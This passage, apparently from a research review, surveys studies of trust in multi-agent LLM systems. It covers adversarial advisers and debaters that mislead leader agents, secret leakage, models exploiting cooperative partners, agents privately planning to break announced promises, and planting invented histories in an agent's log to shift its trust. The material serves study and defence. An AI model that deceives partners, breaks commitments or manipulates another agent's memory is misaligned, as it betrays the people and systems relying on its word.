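A developer can also try to set the threshold directly by specifying how far the agent should trust its partner. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with a custodian agent that held sensitive information and a second agent that asked it for help. They set the custodian's trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and expressed it in the scenario prompts with phrases such as not trusting an employee "at all" or trusting the employee "very much". In one scenario, a gold company's warehouse is on fire, and the manager needs an employee's help to move the gold but is supposed to keep the door code secret.

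Over 1,488 conversations in 19 scenarios, Xu and colleagues counted how often the custodian revealed more than the minimum the task required. These are the leakage rates for each model with the same orchestration software, the program that passes messages between agents:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
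| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Raising the trust level increases average leakage from about 9% to about 55%, but models respond differently to the same level. GPT's leakage rises mostly between 0.1 and 0.5, and Llama-3-8B's between 0.5 and 0.9. Leakage also depends on the orchestration framework. At a trust level of 0.1, DeepSeek leaked in 12% of conversations with one framework, 26% with another and 38% with a third. A developer who wanted a particular leakage rate would therefore have to measure it for each system.

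Xu and colleagues also report that task success rises with trust, which would be a benefit to weigh against the leaks. But their success figures for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its leakage figures, and the chart they cite for success also plots leakage. In a scenario like the warehouse fire, success and leakage may be nearly the same event, because the employee cannot help without the code. The study is therefore evidence about leakage only, and a break-even share cannot be calculated from it.

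Xu and colleagues tried two defences that do not depend on the custodian's attitude. Splitting each secret among several custodians cut Llama-3-8B's leakage at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%. They attribute the rise to the extra messages that splitting requires, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure. A guardian agent that checked outgoing messages had a similar effect, with leakage of 36% at high trust and 9% at low trust. Both defences made leakage depend less on the stated trust level, which is useful if that level is likely to be wrong.

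### How far wording moves the results

Small changes to a warning can matter as much as including one. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, gave a leader agent running on GPT-4o mini a textbook problem about pressure loss in a water pipe. The agent's adviser insisted on a wrong friction formula, which gives 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32.

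With no warning, the leader accepted the wrong answer every time. When the prompt described the adviser as imprecise, the leader rejected the answer in about 30% of trials. The warning "Beware of the misleading advice from your advisor" raised that to 47%, and a statement that the adviser's suggestions had proved wrong in the past raised it to 63%. With about 30 trials per wording, the increase from 47% to 63% is only five trials and could be chance, but the difference between any clear warning and none is too large to be chance.

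The leader's reaction to these wordings is fairly reasonable, since a record of past errors is stronger evidence against an adviser than a remark about imprecision. But the adviser was misleading in every one of these trials, so, as Wiesmeier and colleagues point out, the gains may come from a leader that rejects all advice. In separate runs where every adviser was honest, the warned leader kept looking for a misleading one, discussions grew longer, and more of them ended without a decision.

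The standard prompt told the leader to keep its responses concise, and this instruction had a larger effect than the choice of warning, although it had nothing to do with trust. Without it, rejection rose to as much as 87%. The researchers suspect that a leader with room to write solves the problem itself first and then notices that the adviser's formula is different. The leader was also significantly harder to mislead when it received only the physics question, without the sentences about working in a team. GPT-4o and o3-mini were never misled in the same set-up, but GPT-4o answered correctly only 62% of the time. The study counts any answer other than the adviser's as a rejection, even if that answer is wrong.

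How a prompt describes the setting may limit the effect of a warning. In *Beyond Vibe Decision Theory*, cooperative advice shifted cooperation by up to 34% in competitively framed games, whereas competitive advice shifted it by at most 2% in cooperatively framed ones. An agent whose prompt is mostly about teamwork might therefore give little weight to a one-sentence warning. But this is not a general rule, because the instructions in Peigné and colleagues' laboratory drastically changed the agents' behaviour in a thoroughly cooperative setting.

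Even the layout of a prompt can change how often agents cooperate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent had the same description, that of a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, written either as plain prose or as a bulleted list. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Rewording the instructions in moral terms raised cooperation, while changing how the prompt displayed past rounds made little difference.

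These gaps are larger than almost any effect of a warning reported above. An experiment that compares one warning with one unwarned prompt cannot show whether a difference comes from the warning's meaning or from its wording and layout. A convincing test would use several paraphrases and layouts on several models and report the spread as well as the average. Robinson and colleagues tried a single wording on six models, and Peigné and colleagues tried a single wording of each instruction on five. Their figures are best read as results for those wordings, and a developer who writes a new warning will probably need to measure its effect again.

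### Persuasion in debates

In a debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, and the majority answer wins. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, replaced one of three debaters with an adversary that argued for a wrong answer and never gave way. Over three rounds, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 groups fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on four question sets. For GPT-4o groups, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and the debaters moved away from the adversary's answer as the debate went on. Extra rounds did not reliably help the groups recover.

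*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. A single persuasive agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Simple prompt-based defences did not reliably prevent this. Retrieving documents for the debaters, or having the adversary pick the best of several drafts, could worsen the problem by making bad arguments more credible.

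It makes sense that warning prompts fail in debates. A group does better than a single model only if debaters who are wrong change their minds when someone else is right. A general warning that somebody may be arguing in bad faith applies to the honest debaters as much as to the adversary, so an agent that heeds it discounts corrections along with lies. To do better, the agent has to judge each debater separately.

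## Modelling the partner explicitly

A general warning about partners leaves out how likely a particular partner is to mislead. An agent can try to work this out by keeping a partner model, an explicit estimate of what that partner is like or what it will do next, and revising it as evidence comes in. In the threshold above, a partner model can supply the likelihood ratio *L* for each message and a share *p* specific to that partner.

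### Three separate queries

Robinson and colleagues built a partner model into what they call a vigilance harness, a program that sits between the language model and the task. The model answers questions, while the harness does the arithmetic and makes the choice. For each decision in the adviser tasks, the harness sends the model three queries in separate contexts:

1. The advised-policy query contains the adviser's message and asks only which action it recommends, such as the number of a link.
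2. The value query contains that action but not the message, and asks for a rating *v* on the same scale from −1 to +1 as in the earlier rating test.
3. The baseline query contains the ordinary task, with neither the message nor the rating, and asks what the model would choose by itself.

The adviser's arguments therefore reach only a query that can return nothing but an action. A persuasive message can change which action the model rates, but not how it rates that action. This also keeps good arguments out of the rating. If a benevolent adviser points out a code flaw that the model has overlooked, the value query doesn't receive that information.

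The harness then updates the adviser's utility, *λ*, a number between 0 and 1 for how useful the adviser is to the agent. It treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the probability that a benevolent adviser would recommend such an action, and (1 − *v*)/2 as the probability that a malicious one would. A rating of −0.6 gives 0.2 and 0.8, so the advice is four times likelier to come from a malicious adviser (*L* = 4). Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the current utility to give a posterior:

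*P* = *λ*(1 + *v*) / [*λ*(1 + *v*) + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *v*)].

The harness doesn't adopt *P* outright. It moves part of the way there, by a step that depends on a constant *α* and on how far the rating is from zero:

*λ*<sub>new</sub> = *λ* + *α*|*v*|(*P* − *λ*).

Finally, the harness compares *λ* with *τ*, an estimate of the agent's own skill at the task. If the adviser's action differs from the model's choice, the agent follows the adviser when *λ* is greater than *τ* and otherwise keeps the model's choice.

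The harness needs no feedback from the task, so it can work before the outcome of the advice is known. But if the model consistently misjudges some kind of action, nothing corrects the estimate. A low *λ* can also result from either hostility or ignorance in the adviser, and the difference matters if an ignorant adviser knows more about the next topic.

### A worked example

Robinson and colleagues set *α* at 0.5 and describe the starting utility as a uniform prior, which most likely means 0.5. This example uses a skill of 0.7, close to their models' average solve rate without an adviser.

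Suppose the model rates the advised action −0.6. The posterior is 0.2, so the utility changes by 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.09. This lowers it to 0.41, so the agent keeps its own choice.

If the model rates the advice +0.6 each time, the utility rises from 0.50 to 0.59, then 0.67, then 0.73. Only the third piece of advice overturns the agent's own choice, because a new adviser's utility starts below the agent's skill and has to rise above it.

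The small steps protect the agent from a single mistaken rating, but they also let an adviser gain trust with good advice and then exploit it. After five ratings of +0.6, the utility is 0.83. If the adviser then recommends an action that the model rates −0.6, the utility drops only to 0.75, and the agent takes an action it has itself rated as harmful. The experiments didn't test this, because each adviser was either benevolent or malicious for a whole task.

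Code merging and online buying involve one decision per task. A single positive rating raises the utility from 0.5 to 0.5 + *v*²/4, which exceeds 0.7 only when *v* is above about 0.89. The utility can't exceed 0.75, so an agent whose skill is set above 0.75 will never take advice it disagrees with. Grok 4.5 solved 77% of the code-merging tasks alone, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 80% of the online-buying tasks. If the harness used those figures as their skill, a perfect adviser could not have helped either model on those tasks.

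### Gains and losses

With malicious advisers, the harness raised the average solve rate by 36.4 points, from 31% to 67%. With benevolent advisers, it lowered the rate by 17.2 points, from 91% to 74%. The harness therefore improves the overall solve rate when more than about 32% of advisers are malicious (17.2 / (36.4 + 17.2)). Compared with the awareness prompt, which warned that the advice might be manipulative, the harness did 18.3 points better with malicious advisers and 1.6 points worse with benevolent ones, so it does better overall when more than about 8% of advisers are malicious.

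Ignoring all advice is a harder baseline to beat. The models solved 71% of tasks alone, and the harness brought them close to that figure with either kind of adviser. Good advice had added 19.9 points, of which the harness kept only 2.7. On these averages, the harness beats both plain trust and ignoring everyone only when between 32% and 39% of advisers are malicious, and then by less than half a point.

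The averages hide large differences between tasks. In code merging, the harness is the best of those three policies when 40% to 83% of advisers are malicious. In online buying, the range is 31% to 78%. In web navigation, the models did better alone than with the harness, whichever kind of adviser they had.

Much of the loss with good advisers comes from the skill setting. Robinson and colleagues also ran the harness with the skill fixed at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The table gives the solve rates for the two single-decision tasks. Working alone, the models solved 67% of the code-merging tasks and 68% of the online-buying tasks.

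| Skill setting | Code merging, malicious / benevolent adviser | Online buying, malicious / benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 41% / 98% | 22% / 92% |
| 0.2 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.5 | 55% / 100% | 58% / 93% |
| 0.8 | 67% / 68% | 67% / 70% |
| Estimated for each model and task | 63% / 83% | 67% / 72% |

The arithmetic predicts most of this table. If the utility starts at 0.5, a single rating can't push it below 0.25 or above 0.75. The agent must therefore always follow the adviser when its own skill is 0.2, and never when it is 0.8. The results fit both predictions, which supports reading the prior as 0.5 and suggests that the harness reset for each task.

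With a skill of 0.5, the rule simplifies to following the advice if the model rates it above zero. In these two tasks, that rule gained 14 and 37 points with malicious advisers and lost nothing with benevolent ones, so its break-even share is zero. It also beats ignoring all advice until nearly three quarters of advisers are malicious.

Robinson and colleagues recommend matching the skill setting to the agent's real ability, and they attribute the loss with good advisers to their models' high skill, which leaves less reason to listen. But good advice added 32 points in code merging and 24 in online buying, and the 0.5 setting kept the full gain. The matched setting does better than 0.5 only if roughly 70% or more of advisers are malicious. Picking the best of a few settings after seeing the results overstates how well that setting performs, so the 0.5 rule needs a test on new tasks.

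That rule also failed badly in web navigation, where models with a good adviser solved only 33% of tasks. The models rated good links barely above zero on average (+0.05), presumably because even the right route runs through suspicious pages. Zero is a poor dividing line in that task, since the midpoint between the average ratings of good and bad advice is about −0.29, compared with +0.30 in code merging. A developer with some past ratings could use them to set the likelihoods for each task, instead of assuming that a rating of zero is always neutral evidence.

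This doesn't explain why agents with the harness and a good adviser did worse than agents with no adviser. The harness may have used up its limited moves by switching between the adviser's route and the model's own. With only four web-navigation tasks, it's hard to tell.

The harness also depends on accurate ratings. In the Sokoban puzzles, where the models rated bad moves less harshly than in the main tasks, the awareness prompt protected agents better than the harness did.

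The developer can use the starting utility to account for the share of bad partners, which a warning leaves out. If one adviser in twenty is malicious, the utility could start at 0.95. With a skill of 0.7, the agent would then refuse a single piece of advice only if it rated that advice below about −0.93. That is close to the ideal cut-off of −0.9 when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But the formulas have no term for one mistake being worse than the other. An agent that might install a virus needs a stricter rule than one that might overpay for a used car, and the harness applies the same rule to both unless the developer adjusts the starting utility or the skill setting.

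On average, the harness used more output tokens per action than the awareness prompt, though the amount varied a lot between models. But it also records each rating, so a user can look up why the agent took or refused a piece of advice.

### Predicting the next move

In a repeated game, an agent can use its partner's past moves to predict what the partner will do next. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes, in which each player prefers a different option but both do badly unless they choose the same one. When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it could recognise the alternation within a few rounds when asked to predict the partner's moves. When the researchers had it predict before choosing, it began to alternate too. Prompted this way,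 it also coordinated more successfully with human players.

As with the adviser ratings, the model could make a judgement but didn't use it until the procedure required it to. Information about the partner also helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner defected once, but it became more forgiving when told that its partner sometimes made mistakes.

How an agent should use a prediction of its partner's behaviour depends on the game and the agent's goals. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players gain when one anticipates the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent that expects its partner to cooperate whatever happens does best by defecting.

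### The same skill protects and exploits

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, observed this in a model's reasoning. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played 50 games of the prisoner's dilemma against each of five fixed strategies, with 30 rounds per game and the usual payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0). In the prompt, they showed the model the last ten rounds, told it that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round, and asked which action best served its long-run interest.

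To track the model's beliefs, the researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about the partner's strategy and one about the next move. They read the answers from the probabilities the model gave each option. In the table, "grim" is a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects.

| Partner's strategy | Model's best reply | Partner identified, before → after reasoning | Probability of best move, before → after |
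|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defect | Defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | Defect | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim | Cooperate until it is triggered, then defect | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Identifying a constant defector protects the model, which stops giving away points, but identifying a constant cooperator leads the model to exploit a partner that has done nothing wrong. In one game with a constant cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the other 23. It earned 136 points and its partner earned 21, whereas steady cooperation would have earned each of them 90. In a round that the researchers traced sentence by sentence, the probability of defecting rose sharply within about five sentences of the model concluding that its partner always cooperated.

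The model was following its prompt, since defecting against a constant cooperator serves its own interest. Whether modelling a partner leads to benign behaviour depends on the agent's goal. To stay useful to honest partners, an agent also needs a rule such as tit-for-tat's policy of never defecting first, or a goal that gives weight to the partner's outcome.

Tit-for-tat is the partner for which an accurate partner model would have helped both sides, but the language model did worst against it. Its average probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. The model's own defections had made this partner hard to identify. Once both players defect every round, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a constant defector, and a ten-round history may contain nothing to separate them. A single cooperative move would, because tit-for-tat would return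 it in the next round. That move loses one point, while restoring mutual cooperation gains two points in every later round, but the model seldom managed to restore it.

Missing evidence was only part of the problem. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong view of its partner, it had considered the right view earlier in its reasoning. In one such round, the model considered tit-for-tat near the start, then focused on the idea that its partner was punishing or exploiting it, and defected. The model also expressed less doubt as a game went on, whether or not it was right.

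Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube found that changes in the belief about the partner predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse, for all five partners. This is good evidence that the belief changes first, but weaker evidence that it causes the change in the move. The questions also interrupt the reasoning, so, like the adviser ratings, they might prompt a judgement that the model had not yet made. The study covers one small model and partners that never adapt.

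### Recognising a strategy from outside

A separate classifier can identify the partner's strategy for the agent's language model. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers on simulated play by four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. They recorded each past round as one of the four possible outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, so that a classifier could learn how a player responds to each. In some of the training data, they changed 5% of the moves at random. They then applied the best classifier to games between language models and set aside the cases where its confidence was low, since a player may be following none of the four strategies.

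They built this as a research tool, but an agent could use something similar to label its partners. A classifier would take little compute to run, and the partner couldn't change the label by arguing. It would still have the tit-for-tat problem, because it can't distinguish two strategies that would have made the same moves in the observed history. Accidental moves may help, since a mistaken act of cooperation shows whether the partner returns it.

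A label may also go out of date. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the best strategy unchanged, and ran the games in English and Vietnamese. The language models' cooperation varied with the stakes and the language, and the choice of language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. A partner that reciprocated in small English-language deals might therefore behave differently in a large Vietnamese one, so an agent should become less certain of its estimate when the setting changes.

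### Finding the uncooperative member of a group

In a group, the agent also has to work out which member is uncooperative. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that share a resource, such as a fishing ground, and lose it if they take too much. Groups of only cooperative agents never overused the resource and kept it going for all 12 rounds. Introducing uncooperative behaviour could collapse the system within one to seven rounds.

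The researchers simulated six kinds of uncooperative behaviour: greedy exploitation, strategic deception, threats, punishment, grabbing a first-mover advantage and panic buying. A language model drafted round-by-round plans for each, checked and scored them, and revised the chosen plan as the game went on. Defences based on language models detected some of the six behaviours but largely failed to detect others.

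Sample plans in an earlier version, *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), suggest why some kinds are easier to detect than others. The greedy agent takes 25 units a round from the start and announces, "Going all in from the start," so both its catches and its messages reveal it. The punishing agent takes six to eight units a round for six rounds while warning the others not to exceed eight. When another agent takes 15, the punishing agent switches to 40 a round for the rest of the game. Until then its catches look like a cooperator's, so a detector that tracked only catches would miss it. Its messages reveal the threat, but a detector that flagged every such warning would also flag agents that merely enforce a fair limit.

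Deception is probably harder still, because a deceiver's messages are meant to look cooperative. Human annotators who checked the simulated agents found the intended behaviour in every run for five of the six kinds, but in only 80% of runs for strategic deception. In the other runs, the deception may have been too subtle for the annotators to see, or the simulated agent may have failed to deceive.

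Detectors that rely on conduct are less useful when there is little time to observe it. If a group can lose its resource in the first round, there is no past behaviour to judge, so the group needs a cap on what each member can take or prior knowledge of the members.

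## Remembering a partner's past conduct

An agent that judges a partner by its conduct needs a record of that conduct, as does even the simplest form of reciprocity in a repeated game. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma another round follows with probability *δ*, and that the partner plays grim, meaning it cooperates until the agent defects, then always defects. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that always cooperates expects 3/(1 − *δ*) points. An agent that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating earns more when *δ* is above one half.

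That calculation assumes the partner remembers. A partner with no memory can't make its next move depend on the agent's last one, so defecting earns the agent more in every round, however long the game lasts.

Tit-for-tat requires remembering only one round, but a longer record helps an agent spot partners that cheat occasionally. If a partner defects at random in a tenth of rounds, the chance that it cooperated in both of the last two rounds is 81%, but the chance that it cooperated in all of the last eighty is only about 0.02%.

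A longer record can also do harm, because it keeps old mistakes in view. Suppose two players each refuse to cooperate for as long as they can see a defection by the other, and one of them defects once by accident. If each sees only the previous round, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If each sees two or more rounds, both defect in every round from the second after the accident, earning 1 point each.

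### Longer histories and cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested how much history helps language models. Two or three copies of one model played a game for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round after each one and asked for the highest long-run total. Before each move, the agents could see everyone's choices in the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and they wrote out some brief reasoning. Seven open models played four games, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma. The other three were:

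- The public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or put it in a pool. The pool grows by half and pays out equally to all three.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower one, plus 2 points for the lower claimant and minus 2 for the higher. Cooperating means claiming 5.
- The trust game, in which both players get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. A lone cooperator gets 2 or 0, depending on its role.

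With no history, the models cooperated in 3% to 82% of prisoner's dilemma rounds. When they could see one previous round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time. In the trust game, no model cooperated more than 15% of the time without a history. So far, these results match what the theory predicts.

Beyond two rounds, more history often reduced cooperation. The table shows cooperation rates for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

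| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods game | 3.8% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
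| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

Liu and colleagues found that in ten of the combinations, cooperation stayed at roughly 95% or above for every history of two rounds or more. It declined in the other 18, where the drop between two rounds and eighty ranged from 3 percentage points, for Mistral-7B in the trust game, to 85, for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game, with a median of about 39. The game mattered as much as the model. Longer histories reduced cooperation for only two of the seven models in the prisoner's dilemma, but for six of them in the trust game.

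The researchers ran each setting only three times, and some results varied widely between runs. Llama-4-Scout's 45.8%, for example, has a standard deviation of 24 points. But GPT-OSS-20B's fall in the prisoner's dilemma is too large to attribute to chance.

### Falsified histories

Long prompts can degrade a model's answers for reasons unrelated to cooperation, so Liu and colleagues tested whether length alone was the cause. In the trust game, they always showed the agents eighty rounds, keeping the most recent ones and replacing the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated.

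| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, 2 real | 2 real rounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

The first two columns come from prompts of the same length, so the decline must come from what the history contains. The last column shows that, for three of the models, replacing old defections with an invented history worked much better than hiding them. The invented history was therefore also giving those models a positive reason to cooperate, though the researchers don't stress this. The effect wore off as the share of real rounds grew, and with forty real rounds Llama-4-Scout was back down to 11.6%.

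In a variant with the traveller's dilemma, the invented rounds included mutual defection about as often as it had occurred in the agents' real play. GPT-OSS-20B then cooperated 3.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% when all the invented rounds were cooperative.

Cooperating on the basis of the false history worked here because both players received the same one. Against a real defector, a record like this would have hidden 78 betrayals out of 80. Anyone who can write to an agent's log could therefore raise its trust, just as the planted memories in the simulated chemistry laboratory lowered trust.

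### Training on forward-looking reasoning

The agents' written reasoning changed as histories grew. The models used defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" about as often as before, but used fewer words such as "trust" and "mutual". In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, the cooperative words became 57% rarer between two rounds and eighty. This alone can't show what caused what, since an agent that has stopped cooperating has less reason to write about cooperation. (When the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, longer histories usually did less damage, but the effect of reasoning has its own section below.)

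Liu and colleagues therefore intervened directly. They collected reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game, kept 1,751 passages that dwelt on future rounds and long-term gains, and trained Mistral-7B on them. They then tested the trained model with eighty rounds of history in all four games. Cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 points:

| Game | Before training | After training |
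|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

The model had not simply memorised a label, because the training passages came only from the public goods game and the cooperative move has a different label in the traveller's dilemma. But 98% of the selected passages ended in cooperation, although the researchers had not selected for cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model either to think ahead or to cooperate whatever happens. An agent that always cooperates would also score close to 100% in every game when its partner is a copy of itself. Telling the two apart would require testing the trained model against a constant defector, since an agent that was thinking ahead would stop cooperating after a few rounds.

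### What the copies cannot show

The whole study has the same gap, because every player was a copy of one model and none was an adversary. The results therefore measure the harm a long memory does when both sides are capable of cooperating, but not the protection it gives against adversaries. They can't be used to work out the break-even share of adversaries, at which the protection would equal the harm. A memory of two rounds looks best in these games, but it would miss most of the occasional cheaters described above.

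The closest thing to a test of protection is a set of trust games in which one copy of a model saw two rounds of history and the other saw eighty. The copy with the short memory cooperated more often, by 10 to 28 percentage points depending on the model. For Llama-4-Scout, the rates were 32% and 4%. Liu and colleagues call the first player forgiving and the second grudge-holding, but one could equally say that the first was being exploited, since a lone cooperator in this game scores less than it would under mutual defection.

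How the agent uses its record probably matters more than how long the record is. An agent could keep a long record but summarise it, for example as the share of rounds in which the partner cooperated, weighted towards recent rounds. An old accident would then count for little, but a habit of cheating once in ten rounds would still lower the share. Liu and colleagues suggest summaries and selective forgetting as future work, but didn't test either.

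### Trust scores carried from round to round

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents summarize each other's past conduct as scores. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended action to the others, and chose its real action after hearing all the announcements. It then saw what everyone had done and earned, rated each of the others from 1 (certain to lie or defect) to 5 (reliably does what it announces), and added a sentence or two of assessment. These ratings appeared in the prompt when the agent made its next plan.

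The three models tested, GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, often broke their promises and, judging by their private plans, usually did so on purpose. In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaks were already in the private plan. The same model could be honest in one game and dishonest in another. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, broke no promises in one of the six games and 62% of them in another.

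The groups that mixed models are the most relevant here. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. The cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, and the expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, because the other four pay most of the extra cost, but if everyone orders it each diner ends up with 2 points instead of 3. A lone Llama agent that announced first did badly:

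| Llama's four partners | Llama's average payoff | Partners' average payoff | Llama's rating of partners, rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 | 2.08 | 3.27 |

These gaps appeared in the first round, before there was any past conduct to rate, and persisted through all ten. Judging by the payoffs, the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, while its partners almost always ordered the expensive one.

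Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating the announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. That explanation doesn't fit the ratings well. Llama gave its GPT partners close to the lowest possible rating in the early rounds, yet it still cooperated in nearly a third of the ten rounds. With Claude, it lost mainly to partners that kept their word, since the Claude agents broke their announcements only 14% of the time. A simpler possibility is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whoever its partners are. In groups made up entirely of Llama agents, nearly all of them did so in every round.

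The layout of the prompts may also have weakened the effect of the ratings. The agent read the ratings while planning, but the prompt for its final choice contained only its plan and the others' latest announcements, without the record of promises they had broken. Showing each partner's rating next to its promise would be an easy change to test. The study also didn't test a version without ratings, so it can't show whether they reduced the losses.

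The ratings also followed honesty more closely than cooperation. Llama agents playing among themselves announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 of 3 possible points but gave each other an average rating of 1.07. In the opposite case, a GPT-5.2 agent among four Claude agents ordered the expensive dish throughout, but the Claude agents' rating of it rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five as its announcements became truthful. In both cases, the ratings would have misled an agent deciding whether to cooperate.

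Honesty and cooperation did improve together in one case. Five Claude agents playing a public goods game broke every promise in the first round but only 8% in the last. Their ratings of each other rose from 1.00 to 4.19, and their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with 7.50 under full cooperation. Five GPT-5.2 agents in the same game broke slightly fewer promises in the last round (5%), but their payoff fell from 5.12 to 5.03 because they truthfully announced that they would contribute almost nothing.

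Some of the results have no simple explanation. In the diner's dilemma, two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents scored 4.38 points each, while the GPT-5.2 agents scored 1.53. A developer who mixes models would probably have to test the exact combination.

### Judging peers by their record

An agent may have a good record of its partners' past conduct and not use it. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found this in *Epistemic Context Learning* when they trained two small models to answer mathematics and coding questions with the help of two peers. One peer had been right in all five previous rounds, and the other had always been wrong. They rewarded correct final answers using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward.

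To check whether the models were using the record, the researchers swapped the peers at test time, so that the reliable peer gave a wrong answer and the unreliable one a right answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. In the four comparisons where the peers also showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +2.7 points. The models were evidently judging the answers on their content and paying little attention to who gave them. They weren't checking the answers very carefully either, since accuracy fell by 30 to 68 points when both peers were wrong, across both models and both kinds of question, with and without the peers' reasoning.

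Epistemic Context Learning, the researchers' remedy, splits the work into two stages:

1. The model sees only the peers' past answers and writes a profile of each peer. In one version, it must also name the most reliable peer.
2. The model sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer the raw history. It then gives its own answer.

This resembles the vigilance harness of Robinson and colleagues, which kept the adviser's arguments away from the query that rated the advice. Here, the model has to assess its peers before a persuasive new answer can influence it. The smallest models also received a reward in the first stage for naming the right peer. The same reward lowered accuracy by 4 to 20 points in a model that saw everything at once, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

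The main experiments used eight models, from Qwen 3-4B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and four peers. In the honest setting, the peers were four different models doing their best, one of them much stronger than the others. In the deceptive setting, one peer argued for the right answer and three argued for wrong ones, with subtle errors in their reasoning. These are the average accuracies over the eight models when peers showed their reasoning and the first stage named the most reliable peer:

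| Question set | Alone | Honest peers, no record | Honest peers, with the method | Deceptive peers, no record | Deceptive peers, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 79.3% | 82.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 91.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.9% | 86.9% | 86.6% | 74.7% | 81.3% |

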